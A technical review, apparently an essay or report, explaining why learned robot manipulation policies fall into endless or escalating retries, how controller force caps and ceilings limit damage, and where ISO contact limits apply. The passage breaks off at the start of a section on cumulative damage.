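# Endless, escalating and damaging retries in learned robot manipulation

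## Why learned robot policies keep retrying, and the harm it can do

A robot manipulator is a mechanical arm, usually with a gripper at its end, that picks up, moves and assembles objects. For decades engineers programmed these arms motion by motion, which works well only where every part arrives in the same place. A learned policy is a program that developers instead train, from human demonstrations or by trial and error, to turn camera images and other sensor readings into robot motions. Arms that run learned policies can handle some objects and layouts that nobody programmed for, but they also fail a lot, and many then try again. Retrying often completes the task. When it doesn't, the arm may keep attempting something it cannot do, pressing harder, wearing things out or knocking them about, until a person or a timer stops it.

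### How a learned policy runs

Much recent work on general-purpose manipulation uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are learned policies built on a large pretrained model. They take images and a written instruction, such as "put the grape on the plate", and output robot actions. Developers train them on recorded examples that pair images and an instruction with the motions a robot made (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*).

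The policy runs in a loop. Cameras and joint sensors supply an observation, the policy computes a short sequence of motions (an "action chunk"), and the arm carries out some or all of it before the sensors supply a new observation. The two-armed robot that Zhang and colleagues tested ran 25 control steps a second, which gave it 40 milliseconds per step for sensing, computing and moving.

A policy can behave very differently depending on how much of a chunk the arm completes before the policy gets a fresh observation. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* is a first-hand account by a University of Toronto master's student whose team entered the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a competition in household tasks. The team first had the policy replan at every step, and the robot kept contradicting its own previous motion, for instance by trying to reopen a door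 it was already walking through. When the team let the robot carry out 50 actions, about two seconds of motion, before replanning, performance tripled, and success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. However, the policy can't change its commands during those two seconds if the gripper hits or drops something.

An episode is one run of the robot on one task, from the start to success, a stop or a time limit. Within an episode, the robot may make several attempts at a step, such as a grasp or insertion. A retry is an attempt at a step that has just failed, and a retry loop is a run of retries that nothing in the system is guaranteed to end. A stall is any stretch without progress on the task, whether or not the robot is moving. An arm frozen above a cup has stalled, and so has an arm that keeps closing its gripper on the air beside the cup. Some stalls clear up without help.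 To handle the rest, developers can add a supervisor, a program outside the policy that monitors it and can stop it, redirect it or call a person.

### What retrying is worth

Failed grasps are common. In tests of *VLCP* (2026), a system that rewrites the robot's control code during the episode, 55 of 75 pick-and-place episodes included at least one failed grasp. The system recovered in 27.3% of those episodes. A version that ran its code to the end without checking the result had no way to recover.

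A robot that never retries can be just as useless as one that never stops retrying. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a policy trained on very clean demonstrations that included no recoveries from mistakes. When the gripper closed on empty air, it tended to stay closed and the episode failed, because the training data had almost no examples of a robot reopening a gripper it had just closed. The developers added a hand-written rule that opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of the task where it was never closed in training. That rule alone roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where failed grasps were common.

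A policy can also learn to retry without anyone deliberately teaching it to. The Toronto student reports that, after pre-training on 22 household tasks, the robot began to back away from an object it had failed to grasp, turn, and try again. When it hit a door frame, it changed its angle and tried again. According to the student, no training demonstration showed either behaviour, and the team discovered them only by watching evaluation runs. The student gives no counts, and the entry's final score was 1.78%, so this is little evidence of how often the retries worked. The winning team saw similar behaviour after training on 50 tasks. Its robot sometimes reopened an empty gripper unprompted, but the team found that this was rare and did little to improve the overall score.

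Still, two teams saw recovery behaviour that their demonstrations did not contain. A reviewer therefore cannot use a policy's training data to rule out retries, or to predict how many times the robot will retry.

### Why persistence has no natural end

The simplest reason a policy keeps retrying is that it may have no output that means "stop, this cannot be done". In *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a robot action is seven numbers that can only move the gripper (three numbers), turn it (three) and open or close it (one).

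A policy can output no motion, but somebody looking at a motionless arm can't tell whether it has finished, got stuck or stopped for good. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested pi-0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on putting objects into containers. If another object was already in the container, the robot often stood completely still, probably because the scene resembled a finished task.

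Where a robot can choose to finish, retry or ask its user, that option may come from a layer outside the learned policy, as in *A Physical Agentic Loop for Language-Guided Grasping with Execution-State Monitoring* (2026), which also caps the number of retries. Without that option, only a time limit ends a failing run. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) covers 510 simulated test episodes in each of three set-ups, in which a general-purpose AI model either controlled the robot directly or could call on a learned policy. In all three, most of the unsuccessful episodes ran until the simulator's step limit, though some of those robots may have been slow rather than looping. Test benches normally have such a limit, but a robot in a kitchen has one only if someone set it.

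Training doesn't teach the policy to quit either. People demonstrate tasks they can do, and the usual training set consists of runs that ended well. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, training minimises −E[log π(a | v, ℓ)], where a is the demonstrated action, v the images, ℓ the instruction and π(a | v, ℓ) the probability the policy gives to that action; E averages over the demonstrations. The data contain no scenes in which the right response is to give up, so such scenes contribute nothing to that average.

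The robot's behavior in such a scene depends on which demonstrated scenes look similar. *FoRe* (2026), a method for recovering from failed grasps, addresses policies that rely too heavily on the arm's own joint and gripper readings. Because transport comes straight after grasping in a successful demonstration, such a policy may go on to carry an object it never picked up. The BEHAVIOR robots froze instead. If the scene after a miss still looks like the start of a grasp, the most likely output is presumably another grasp. The same gap in the data can therefore make an arm freeze, carry on empty-handed or keep retrying the grasp, and it is hard to predict which a given policy will do.

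Most earlier VLAs also have no memory of previous attempts, because they act only on the current observation (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026, *MEM*). If a missed grasp leaves the scene unchanged, such a policy receives the same input as before and computes the same range of actions. Many VLAs choose their actions with some randomness, so the next grasp may differ slightly and work. But the tenth attempt is based on no more information than the first, and if the task is impossible, the policy keeps trying until the episode ends.

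A battery-fitting experiment in *MemBodied* (2026) isolates this effect fairly well. The robot had to insert two batteries and test their orientation with a meter. After a failed test the meter returned to rest, so the current image no longer showed what the robot had tried. A memoryless version of the VLA pi-0 and a policy with memory inserted both batteries at similar rates (20 and 23 of 50 runs). After a failed test, the memoryless policy made a median of four further attempts and completed the task in 8 of 20 runs, while the policy with memory usually needed at most one further attempt and completed the task in 20 of 23.

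A memory written in words seems to help in a similar way. In the robot logs from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy without memory could stay stuck after a failed grasp until time ran out. The version with memory could record that the object was not secured, reopen the gripper and try again.

Memory alone is not a cure, though. Torne and colleagues mention a known fault in which a policy with access to its own past learns to copy its previous actions, which could reinforce a robot's looping, although they did not have to correct for this in their own system. Even a policy that remembers every failed attempt can still output only motions, so it cannot report that it is stuck.

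Finally, the usual measure of quality, success rate, favors policies that keep retrying. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran four policies through 320 episodes on a low-cost real arm and counted an episode as a success if the objects ended up in the right state without human help. Under this standard definition, success on the fifth attempt counts the same as success on the first. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others. Its success rate is 30% if the time limit allows one attempt and 83% if it allows five (1 − 0.7⁵). A developer who uses success rate to choose between two versions will tend to pick the more persistent one, even though success rate doesn't record any collisions before the successful attempt. Yu and Qiu also report a recovery rate, the share of failure events after which the robot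 got back on track. This is a better measure because it counts every failure event, but it doesn't account for force or wear.

### Two loops on record

Yu and Qiu sorted failed trials into four categories, one of which was "repetition loop". *VLCP* reports similar behavior in VLA-0, the learned policy it used for comparison. Once a failure started, the robot typically stalled or repeated the error, for example by grasping just behind the object every time. Two cases show in more detail how a loop can arise.

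Xu and colleagues tested policies on a real arm, with the target so tightly surrounded by other objects that the robot had to push them aside before it could fit its gripper around anything. They ran each policy through 80 trials, 50 of them with an unfamiliar object, container or background. Pi-0.5 reliably cleared the clutter, but when both the object and the background were unfamiliar, it sometimes hesitated to grasp the target and kept pushing when there was nothing left to clear. In a separate, simpler task, a black cloth background was enough to trigger repeated cycles of picking up and releasing the object.

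Xu and colleagues suggest that pi-0.5 often failed to identify the target, and it did twice mistake an eggplant for a grape. But this can't be the whole explanation, because pi-0.5 sometimes kept pushing with the grape already in its gripper. So did BayesVLA, Xu and colleagues' own policy, which recognised the grape more reliably. *APT* (2026) describes the same behaviour in pi-0.5 and in its own policy, and attributes its own policy's lapses to poor detection of when a sub-task is over. That explanation fits more of the evidence, including a failed BayesVLA run in which the arm blocked one camera, the object blocked the other, and the policy had kept no earlier images to use instead.

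The other case comes from simulation, where Li and colleagues added a supervisor to a VLA. The supervisor is a layer of programs that choose the target object, monitor progress and, when something goes wrong, either reselect the target or take over with a scripted grasping or placing routine. Removing the scripted routines lowered average success from 78.7% to 54.7%. In one episode, though, the robot was instructed to pick up the bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate. The system identified the right bowl, but the gripper approached it and repeatedly failed to grasp it, so the robot never got as far as the plate.

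Two features of the design are relevant to cases like this one, though Li and colleagues do not blame either for the failure. First, during picking, the stall test counts any sufficiently large gripper movement as progress, even if the gripper gets no closer to the object. An arm that keeps moving and missing may therefore pass the test, though a separate time limit on each phase can still catch it. Second, when the scripted routine uses up its budget, control returns to the VLA, and the outer program stops only when the simulator reports the end of the task or the episode's execution budget runs out.

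### How the hazards feed one another

Retrying has four hazards: looping, increasing force or speed, accumulating damage, and a disordered scene. Each can occur alone, and even a first attempt can break a glass. They are worse together, as an invented but ordinary example shows.

A robot has to slide a plastic food box onto a fridge shelf. A jar lid has rolled to the back of the shelf, where the cameras can't see it, and the box stops three centimetres short. The image after the push looks almost the same as the image before it, so the robot pushes again, and the cycle repeats.

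The force can rise even if nothing in the policy represents force. Many arms follow position commands through a controller that behaves like a spring, so the motors push harder the further the gripper lags behind the commanded position. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a command two centimetres past the point where the box is stuck produces 10 newtons. If the software adds each new inward step to the last commanded position instead of the measured one, the gap soon reaches six centimetres and the force 30 newtons. If the lid then slips aside, the arm closes the whole gap in one fast movement.

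Repeated pushes also crack a corner of the box, wear the rubber on the gripper's fingers smooth, and heat up the motors. The cracked corner catches on the edge of the shelf and the smooth fingers slip, so later attempts are less likely to succeed than the first, which leads to more retries.

Then the box slips out of the gripper, swings sideways and tips a bottle over. The force and damage in this example follow from ordinary mechanics, but experimenters have seen robots disturb scenes like this. In *VLCP*, grasps that closed short or off-centre sometimes nudged the object, and a series of them could use up the episode before the robot managed a clean lift. A disturbed scene is harder for a policy trained on tidy demonstrations, because small errors carry it into situations that the training data never covered, where, as Zhang and colleagues explain, further errors compound. The disturbance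 can even make a feasible task impossible. In the clutter trials of Xu and colleagues, BayesVLA sometimes pushed the eggplant it was supposed to pick up out of the workspace.

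## Limiting force and speed in every attempt

In the fridge example, the robot pressed with 30 newtons because of how its controller turns a blocked motion into a push, not because anyone told it to use that force. An engineer can limit the force in the controller without retraining the policy. The limit works from the first attempt, before any supervisor has had time to notice a failure. However, it applies only to the force the controller commands, and the force that reaches the object can be much higher.

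### How a blocked arm builds up force

Engineers call the spring-like control in that example impedance control. The policy sets a target position, and along one direction the spring force is

F = K(x_target − x_actual)

where K is the stiffness in newtons per metre, x_target is the position the policy asked for and x_actual is the position the joint sensors measure. In free space the gripper keeps up with the target, so the force stays small. Once something blocks it, x_actual stops changing and the gap grows.

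Suppose K is 1,000 N/m, so each millimetre of gap adds one newton, and the policy advances the target by 2 mm per step. If the software adds those 2 mm to the last target, ten blocked steps open a gap of 20 mm, and the force reaches 20 N. That takes 0.4 seconds at 25 steps a second, the rate at which Zhang and colleagues ran their two-armed robot. If the software instead adds the 2 mm to the measured position, the gap never exceeds 2 mm and the force stays at 2 N while the arm is stuck.

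Measuring from the real position limits the force to 2 N, which may be too weak for legitimate work such as seating a plug. The limit also holds only if the software measures the position again at every step. A policy that outputs a chunk of 50 actions, all planned from the position at the start of the chunk, can still move the target 100 mm into an obstacle, which produces 100 N at this stiffness.

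A more dependable fix is to let the policy set the target anywhere, but cap the gap that the controller acts on. With a cap of 10 mm, the spring force reaches 10 N after five blocked steps and rises no further, whatever the policy does next. This works for controllers whose force depends only on the current gap. Some position controllers also add up the error over time (the "integral" term of a PID controller). Their force keeps growing against an obstacle even when the target doesn't move, so they need a separate limit on that sum.

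### A cap in a published controller

*SERL* (2024) describes a software suite for training robots by trial and error on real hardware, and its controller has a cap of this kind. The policy sends ten targets a second, while the controller runs 1,000 times a second, so each target lasts for 100 control steps. At every one of those steps the controller compares the target with the measured position. If the gap is larger than a limit Δ, it pulls the target back to distance Δ. The force from the spring and its damping then cannot exceed

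k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

where k_p is the stiffness (K above), k_d the damping coefficient and f the control frequency.

The damping term makes this bound looser than it may appear. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a 10 mm cap, the spring term is 10 N, but with an illustrative damping coefficient of 50 N·s/m, the damping term is 1,000 N. Reaching that extreme would require the gap to swing from one end of its range to the other within a millisecond, which does not happen when an arm is stuck. Once the arm is pressing steadily, the damping force is close to zero and the limit is about 10 N. Reviewers should still ask for measured peak forces, because stiffness times cap is not a guaranteed limit.

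The developers could instead have limited the policy's output to tiny steps. They decided against this because a circuit board tolerates so little force that Δ has to be on the order of micrometres, and a policy moving in micrometre steps would need an impractically long episode just to reach the board. Inside the fast loop, the cap hardly affects free movement, because the gripper keeps up and the target can advance by another Δ at every control step. With a Δ of 0.05 mm and 100 control steps per policy step, the gripper can still travel 5 mm per policy step. Softening the spring would also lower the force, but it would make the arm less accurate.

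The limit also belongs in the fast loop because the policy reacts too slowly. If a target is moving at 100 mm per second when the gripper hits something, the target gets 10 mm ahead of the gripper during one policy step of a tenth of a second, which adds 10 N before the policy can respond. A policy that replans every two seconds, like the Toronto team's, takes twenty times as long to respond.

*SERL* reports logs of two movements of a Franka Panda, a widely used research arm. The controller clipped the target when the arm was commanded into a hard surface and the inward commands continued, but not when the arm was commanded to move fast through the air. The logs plot positions, so they confirm that the cap engages but don't show how hard the arm pressed. The cap doesn't rule out delicate work, since a policy trained with this controller inserted a circuit-board component in all 100 test trials.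 *SERL* also sets each target from the arm's current position, so a stuck arm has this protection as well as the cap.

ROS Index's public documentation, *SERL Franka Controllers*, includes a script that shows how to change the cap from another program, which is convenient in a laboratory. For a deployed robot, a reviewer should find out exactly which programs can change that setting, because the cap does not guarantee a limit if the policy or its supervisor can raise it.

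### Pressing on within one attempt

Force can rise because the arm keeps pressing within a single attempt, because a designer made the robot press harder after a failure, or because a policy learned to do so without anyone intending it. Researchers have measured continued pressing within an attempt and have built and tested deliberate escalation, but there is very little evidence on unintended escalation in learned policies.

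The best data on continuing an attempt despite resistance come from *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study. A robot had two minutes to reach through 25 to 28 closely packed objects on a cabinet shelf, pick up a red target at the back with a suction cup and bring it out. It could almost never avoid contact, so it had to push objects aside without damaging them.

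To find out how much force is too much, the researchers drove the arm by remote control into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until the cup cracked or the box buckled or tore. They did this three times with each object and averaged the highest forces. The averages were 6 N at any single point on the tactile sensors and 26 N for the total force on the tool. They needed both measurements because the force of a single contact cannot be read from the total, and the tactile sensors do not detect contacts on the rest of the arm. Since these forces did damage, a safe limit for the same objects would have to be lower.

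They then trained policies on the same 100 human demonstrations, with and without access to the force readings, and tested each policy in 40 trials. They counted a failed reaction whenever the force exceeded either threshold and the tool moved less than half a centimetre in the next 0.8 seconds. The policy without force readings failed to react 412 times, or about ten times per trial. The policy with both kinds of force reading failed 22 times, or about once every two trials. One long press can presumably be counted several times, so these are not 412 separate incidents, but the gap is far too large for repeated counting to explain it.

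The policy with force readings learned to limit its force from demonstrators who had to limit theirs. They saw a red warning when they reached 80% of either threshold, and the system ended any demonstration that stayed over a limit for too long. The other policy trained on the same retreats without the force readings that had prompted them, and Brouwer and colleagues suspect that it associated the retreats with irrelevant details of the image. Policies that lacked some of the force readings often pulled away from objects when nothing was pressing hard, so a robot without force sensing can press too hard and also retreat needlessly in the same episode.

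Force sensing also raised the success rate by 80% in relative terms, so gentler contact did not reduce performance in this task. The robot still failed to react 22 times. In those cases it stayed in hard contact, though its force did not necessarily keep rising. Sensing makes excessive force less frequent but does not eliminate it, so the controller still needs a force cap.

### Pressing harder on purpose

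A person who fails to wipe a mark off a board presses harder, which is often the right response. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built this response into a robot in *Tactile-VLA*. Their policy outputs a target force along with each target position. In one version, the model also stops at fixed intervals to check whether the task has succeeded. If it hasn't, the model infers the cause from the force readings and generates a new instruction for the next attempt.

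The researchers trained this version on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to wipe a whiteboard. They annotated the failures with corrective text, such as a note that the force was too light and the next try should use 5 N. When they then gave the robot a blackboard, which it had never encountered in training, its first wipe, at 3.5 N, left the chalk in place. It raised the force to 6.7 N and the chalk came off. The version with the reasoning step succeeded on the blackboard 80% of the time, compared with 15% for the version without it. An ordinary VLA never succeeded and kept repeating the same weak wipe.

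This is a counterexample to the idea that a robot should never respond to failure with more force. The task was possible, but the first attempt was too gentle, and a robot with fixed force would have kept repeating it. However, nothing in the test could break. With a jammed glass, the model would have no sign that more force was a mistake until the glass cracked.

The largest force in a policy's training data is not a reliable estimate of the largest force it will use. In the blackboard experiment, Huang and colleagues taught the robot to press harder after a weak wipe. It then pressed with 6.7 N, 34% more than the 5 N associated with the training attempts. Similarly, after learning to insert a USB plug "softly" and "hard", the robot used 2.57 N for "hard" and 2.94 N for "harder", a word that was not in its training. In both cases, the policy extrapolated from what people had taught it and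 did not discover escalation by itself.

Such a case is easy to imagine in a policy trained by trial and error. The reward in *SERL* depends on whether the task looks complete, so if a hard shove completes it, the reward does not discourage shoving. It is unclear whether policies in practice learn to press harder with each failure. In the unprompted retries that the Toronto student described, the robot approached from a new angle, and the student did not report any forces.

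A designer can let the policy use any force up to a fixed ceiling. A ceiling of 10 N would still allow the 6.7 N wipe that worked on the blackboard, while preventing the robot from escalating to 30 N.

The arm's force limit doesn't restrict how hard the fingers squeeze, either. Huang and colleagues control the two forces separately, using the gripper's position to control the force on the outside world and the gap between its fingers to control the grip force. In ten trials per object, an ordinary VLA never lifted a blueberry or a paper box without visibly deforming it, while their policy succeeded ten times with the blueberry and nine with the box. Grip force therefore needs its own limit. Even then, repeated gentle grasps can deform soft produce because damage adds up across attempts.

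### Bigger movements and higher speeds

Some recovery methods escalate motion instead of force. Diffusion policies produce a motion by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. To save time, *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prediction based on the previous motion. On a low-cost real arm, this sometimes led to a deadlock, in which successive commands became nearly identical and too small to overcome joint friction, and the arm stopped short of the object.

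The remedy compares successive action sequences. If they hardly differ, the program scales the prediction down and adds random noise before refining it into a motion. The best results came from keeping 20% to 40% of the predicted action and adding a good deal of noise. Without noise, the robot failed in all 20 episodes of each task. With a moderate amount, it succeeded in up to 100% of episodes, and with the largest amount it again failed in all of them.

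*STEP* reports neither contact forces nor damage, and its two real-world tasks were placing a cube on a plate and stacking one cube on another. The stall test looks only at the commands. An arm held back by friction and an arm pressed against a shelf could both produce a run of near-identical commands, and the program would add noise in either case. The noise is harmless beside a loose cube but may do damage in a tight fit. In *FORGE-plus*, a simulation study of robot assembly, Rah and Oh (2026) tried to train a policy by trial and error to fit a gear with 0.4 mm of clearance. A modest level of random motion broke 40 of 64 fragile gears and seated only one gear in 320.

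There is less evidence about speed than about force. *STEP* shows that a designer may deliberately make a stalled robot move more boldly, but it did not measure whether the robot also moved faster. None of the evidence here shows a learned policy that speeds up with each failure. The mechanics still justify a speed limit, because a cap on the gap between commanded and actual position does not restrict fast movement through free space. *SERL*'s developers designed their cap to allow such movement.

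When a moving gripper hits a stiff object, its kinetic energy goes into compressing the contact. If the arm and gripper have an effective mass m, arrive at speed v and meet a surface of stiffness k, and if the controller's own push and any damping are small enough to ignore, the peak force is

F = v·√(m·k)

For a mass of 3 kg and a surface stiffness of 30,000 N/m, that gives 30 N at 0.1 metres per second and 60 N at 0.2. The formula includes neither the ceiling nor the cap, so an attempt that begins with a faster approach hits harder even if every commanded force stays the same.

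The cap does help when an obstacle suddenly gives way. Without damping, the energy stored in a stretched spring can accelerate the arm to a speed of up to (gap)·√(K/m). For the same 3 kg arm and a spring of 1,000 N/m, a 20 mm gap can produce 0.37 metres per second and a 10 mm gap half that. If the arm then strikes something as stiff as the surface above, those speeds correspond to about 110 N and 55 N. A 20 N push on a jammed lid can therefore become a 110 N impact when the lid slips aside. Damping in real controllers lowers these figures, but the robot still needs a speed limit near objects as well as a force ceiling.

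### A ceiling that recovery cannot raise

Rah and Oh tested a recovery system that may do almost anything except raise its own force ceiling. The robot has to place a gear on a shaft or a bottle in a wine rack. Before the episode, a language model reads a text description of the object, including its material and shape, and proposes a ceiling. For a gear made of ABS, a common plastic, it proposed about 10 N. Each simulated gear has its own breaking force, 38 N on average with a spread of 5 N. Neither the policy nor the language model has access to this value.

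A clamp in the fast control loop cuts every commanded force to the ceiling before the simulation advances. There is also a fixed limit of 120 N in case the language model proposes something absurd. When an attempt fails, the language model reads a short text summary of the recent forces and picks from a menu of five actions:

- retract and approach again
- wiggle in search of the hole
- rotate to align the part
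- put the part down and grasp it again
- abort

More force is not one of the options the model can choose. Its reply includes a value for the force ceiling, but the software overwrites that with the original value, so a mistaken reply can't change the ceiling.

The system uses two tests to detect a failed attempt. The jam detector triggers on sustained contact without net downward progress. Brief spikes in force don't trigger it, because a gear that scrapes its way down the shaft is still making progress. The hover detector triggers when the robot stays above the shaft without touching anything. This can happen when the gear has tilted 7 to 10 degrees in the gripper, too far to fit, and the policy backs off. A test based on force alone would miss this failure because the force is zero.

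On the bottle task, the jam detector caught a bottle wedged on the rim of the rack at 16.1 N, below the 23.3 N at which the bottle would have broken. In all nine test episodes, the system then seated the fragile bottle within two or three attempts without breaking it.

For the gear, Rah and Oh compared several force ceilings over about 200 episodes each, using the Franka arm's standard gripper. With the 10 N ceiling, the robot seated every gear and broke none. With a ceiling 5 N below each gear's breaking force, about 33 N on average, it broke 49.8% of the gears, and no real system would have the information needed to set that ceiling. With a ceiling of 60 N for every gear, it broke all of them. With 120 N, the policy had so little relevant training that it never brought the gear down to the shaft, and no episode finished.

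These figures reflect both the clamp and the policy's own behavior, because the policy receives the ceiling as an input and presses harder when it is higher. The 60 N result is also inconsistent. If every gear broke, the average peak force should be higher than the average breaking force of 38 N, but the reported average peak is 34.6 N. Perhaps the log misses the final instant before a gear breaks. The ordering of the three ceilings is probably sound, but I would not rely on the exact forces.

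In the recovery test, Rah and Oh made the gear slip by 5 mm in the gripper at the start of every episode. The slip tilted the gear, so only a new grasp could solve the problem. They compared five responses on two grippers, with 25 episodes for each combination. In the response that pressed harder, the force ceiling rose by a factor of 1.25 after each failed attempt. The table shows how many of the 25 episodes ended with the gear seated and how many with it broken. In the rest, the robot ran out of time.

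| Response to failure | Robotiq 2F-140 gripper | Franka gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from the menu using the force record | 10 seated, 3 broken | 16 seated, 3 broken |
| Choose from the menu at random | 7 seated, 3 broken | 8 seated, 0 broken |
| Follow hand-written rules | 0 seated, 0 broken | 0 seated, 0 broken |
| Raise the ceiling by 1.25 each time | 0 seated, 0 broken | 1 seated, 24 broken |
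| No recovery | 0 seated, 5 broken | 0 seated, 0 broken |

Raising the force ceiling destroyed nearly every gear on the Franka gripper. It had no effect on the Robotiq because the tilted gear never took any load, and the largest force was only 16.5 N. The actual fault in both cases was the tilt, which more force did not address. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures that do need more force, like the chalk on the blackboard.

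The fixed ceiling didn't make recovery safe either. Three fragile gears still broke on each gripper. On the Robotiq, five broke without any recovery, because the policy continued the same attempt and eventually pressed the tilted gear into the tip of the shaft. Leaving a failed policy alone can therefore do more damage than interrupting it.

*FORGE-plus* is a preprint by two independent researchers, and all its results come from simulation. With 25 episodes per condition, 24 broken gears is a clear result, but the difference between 10 and 7 seated gears could easily be due to chance. The two grippers also ran different versions of the policy with different time limits, so the grippers alone may not explain the difference in their results. The simulator supplied the positions of the parts, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves. A simulated gear breaks when a single force peak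 exceeds its limit and otherwise stays undamaged. Real plastic can weaken under repeated loads, so the study probably understates how much retries damage a fragile part.

### Why the ceiling must sit well below the breaking force

The 33 N ceiling failed to protect a gear that breaks at 38 N because of overshoot, the amount by which the real contact force exceeds the commanded one. An overshoot of about 15% is enough to break the gear. Rah and Oh recorded peaks of 45 to 54 N as the gear entered the shaft, roughly one and a half times the ceiling.

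Overshoot also means that escalating force causes damage on an earlier attempt. If the ceiling starts at 10 N and rises by a factor of 1.25 with each attempt, and the real force always peaks at 1.5 times the ceiling, the peak on attempt n is 15 × 1.25ⁿ⁻¹ newtons.

| Attempt | Ceiling (N) | Real peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 23.4 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
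| 5 | 24.4 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 30.5 | 45.8 |

A part that breaks at 38 N survives five attempts and fails on the sixth. The ceiling is only 30.5 N on that attempt, so someone watching the ceiling alone would not expect the failure. A weaker part from the same batch, which breaks at 28 N, fails on the fourth attempt. The blackboard robot escalated faster, nearly doubling its force from 3.5 N to 6.7 N in one step. At that rate, the 38 N part would fail on the third attempt.

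The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the overshoot in *FORGE-plus* wasn't a fixed multiple of the ceiling. Under the 10 N ceiling on the Franka gripper, the average peak was 14.9 N and the highest was 20.2 N, about twice the ceiling. Under the 33 N ceiling, the average peak was barely above the ceiling and the highest was about 1.6 times it. This would happen if part of the overshoot came from the speed of impact, which doesn't fall in proportion to the ceiling.

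Peak forces were much higher in retries than in clean attempts. With the ceiling still at about 10 N, recovery episodes on the Robotiq gripper peaked at 23.0 N on average and 48.3 N at most, almost five times the ceiling. Rah and Oh attribute the breaking of fragile objects under their own method to this harder pressing after a recovery, but they don't separate its causes. One possible cause is a wedged part, which can turn a modest push into larger sideways forces. Another is the simulation, where collisions between rigid objects can produce exaggerated spikes, so I expect the forces on a real robot to differ.

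A sensible force ceiling is the breaking force of the weakest part the robot is likely to touch, divided by the largest overshoot ratio seen in testing. If the weakest gear breaks at 28 N, a ratio of 2 gives a ceiling of 14 N, while the ratio of almost 5 from the recovery episodes gives one below 6 N. A developer who measures overshoot only on clean runs may therefore set the ceiling too high for a robot that retries.

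If a very low ceiling leaves the robot unable to do the job, it is better to reduce the overshoot. Rah and Oh used a soft controller and limited how far the arm could move per step. Their gentlest insertions came from a better grasp. When the simulated robot picked the gear up from the table, instead of starting with it pinned in the gripper, the gear sat more centrally between the fingers and the average peak force fell from 15.9 N to 5.4 N under the same ceiling.

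Another option is a cut-off that reacts to measured contact force, which Rah and Oh mention but did not build. It would catch some of what the clamp misses, depending on the sensor's quality. *SERL* avoided relying on force sensors partly because of noise and calibration. In the clutter study, the force estimate from the arm's joints could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 3.3 N. A cut-off based on that estimate could enforce a limit of 26 N reasonably well, but not one of 6 N. The tactile sensors could detect changes of about 0.5 N, but only where they covered the tool.

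### Stopping can crush a part too

Stopping the arm may not end a failed attempt safely. If an impedance-controlled arm is pressing with 10 N when the software freezes its target, it keeps pressing with 10 N. The force can jump if the software then switches to a stiffer mode to hold the arm in place. A 10 mm gap between the target and the arm's actual position produces 10 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 200 N at 20,000 N/m.

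Something like this happened during the development of *FORGE-plus*. When an attempt reached the time limit meant to end failing attempts, the software switched the arm from the soft controller to the stiff joint drives it used for precise transport. Once, a gear was still wedged when the software made this switch, and the drives crushed it with 213 N. This was the largest force of the episode, far above both the gear's ceiling and the fixed 120 N limit. The drives presumably acted outside the clamp, so the limit on ordinary insertion didn't protect the gear.

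Rah and Oh responded with a rule that the stiff drives may engage only when the contact force is below 0.5 N. In practice, a robot should first move its target back to the measured position so that the spring relaxes, then retreat the way it came, and lock its joints only once it is clear. The retreat also needs its own limits. In another incident, the robot lowered a gear to the table without allowing for how far the gear hung below the arm, and the force reached 319 N.

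Ending a successful attempt too late can also cause damage. Rah and Oh trained the robot to decide when to let go of the gear. When the training examples placed the release 20 control steps after the gear was seated, the arm kept pressing until then and broke 36% of the fragile gears. With a delay of five steps, it released all 256 without breaking any. Anyone checking a force limit should therefore test it during timeouts, aborts, emergency stops and releases, as well as during insertion.

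### What the ISO limits protect

The best-known official limits on contact between robots and their surroundings come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it. The current edition of the second part, from February 2025, covers the safety of industrial robot applications and robot cells from integration to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, supplements both parts with safety requirements for collaborative industrial robot systems and their work environment (ISO, 2016). In collaborative operation, robots and people share the same workspace (BSI, 2016).

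These contact limits are meant to protect people, not the part in the gripper or the other objects on the shelf. A push that doesn't hurt a worker's arm can crack a glass, so a robot can stay within the limits and still break the objects it handles.

Both documents also cover only some robots and settings. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although ISO adds that its principles can be useful elsewhere. It remains in force, but ISO has marked it for revision. The second part of ISO 10218 excludes places the public can access, according to its catalogue entry (ISO, 2025). Neither document therefore covers the kitchen robot with the food box.

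A limit that protects objects has to be set some other way, for instance by breaking samples, as Brouwer and colleagues did with cups and tea boxes, or by making a cautious estimate based on the material. Where people are nearby, the robot also needs a limit that protects them, and the controller should enforce the lower of the two.

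## Tracking damage and disorder across attempts

A force ceiling applies to each push separately. Under a 10 N ceiling, the fortieth push at 9 N is as acceptable as the first, even though by then the object may be bruised, the motors hot, and a neighboring bottle close to the edge of the shelf.

Harm can build up across attempts in the object (bruises, dents, growing cracks), the robot (hot motors, worn fingers and sensors) or the scene (things nudged, toppled or pushed out of reach). Each needs its own measurements, because a camera can show that a bottle has toppled but not that a motor is hot, and it may miss a bruise under a tomato's skin.

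### Bruises, heat and wear

In *Just Add Force for Contact-Rich Robot Policies*, Xie, Caldararu and Correll (2024) trained one policy that could read and set its grip force and a "position-only" policy that worked from images, an instruction and the gripper's position. Each policy tried to grasp each of ten objects ten times. The force policy succeeded in 82% of attempts and the position-only policy in 54%.

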